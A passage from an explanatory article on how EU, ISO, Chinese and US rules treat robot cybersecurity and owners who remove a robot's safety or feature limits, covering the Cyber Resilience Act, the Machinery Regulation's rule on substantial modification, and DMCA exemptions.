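The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more widely, including consumer robots. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Makers must now report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, including security by default and updates during a support period, apply from 11 December 2027. The act exempts products developed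 exclusively for defence, such as purpose-built military robots.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where security affects safety. One part of the standard covers robot makers and another covers the companies that install the robots. China has a security standard for service robots, which VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* lists as GB/T 45502-2025. The GB/T prefix marks a recommended national standard, and both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

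The United States relies on a mix of narrower rules. California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features since 2020. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, one way to comply is to give each device its own password. The shared password on Yarbo's robots would not qualify. Federal workplace rules require employers to lock off a machine's power before anyone services it. The Cyber Trust Mark, a federal security label for connected consumer products, is voluntary.

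### What the law requires of owners

Most of these measures protect owners from other people but do little to restrain owners. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, but a user who removes a speed cap has authorised that change. California's law goes further and states that makers have no duty to prevent users from modifying their own devices. ISO 10218 and China's standard set requirements for products and installations, so they can't by themselves forbid owners from doing anything.

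Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, a Cypriot news report, explains that under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification", changing a machine's use or how dangerous it is, counts as its manufacturer. They must repeat the safety approval and the technical documentation. A warehouse that removed its robots' force limits could therefore take on the maker's legal duties. The regulation exempts non-professional owners who modify a machine for their own use, so it would not apply to someone who unlocked a lawnmower at home.

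American copyright law comes closest to banning the removal of a robot's limits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the locks on copyrighted software, which includes a robot's firmware. Exemptions renewed in October 2024 let owners of consumer devices bypass locks for maintenance and repair, and let researchers do so for good-faith security work. They don't generally cover giving a robot abilities that its maker switched off. They also don't permit anyone to sell tools for bypassing locks, so a business like CopterSafe would face greater legal risk than a customer who repaired a drone.

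Copyright law protects a digital lock even when the limit it enforces has nothing to do with safety. Switching on a dance that Unitree disabled in a cheaper humanoid could break the same rule as removing the software that keeps the robot from hitting people. Aviation and workplace laws are a better basis for distinguishing these cases because they deal with danger to other people.

After an accident, investigators may also find it easier to prove whether an owner had altered the limits, because the Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their safety software, including legitimate ones. An owner with root access could delete that record if it were on the main computer, so it should be kept in the safety controller.
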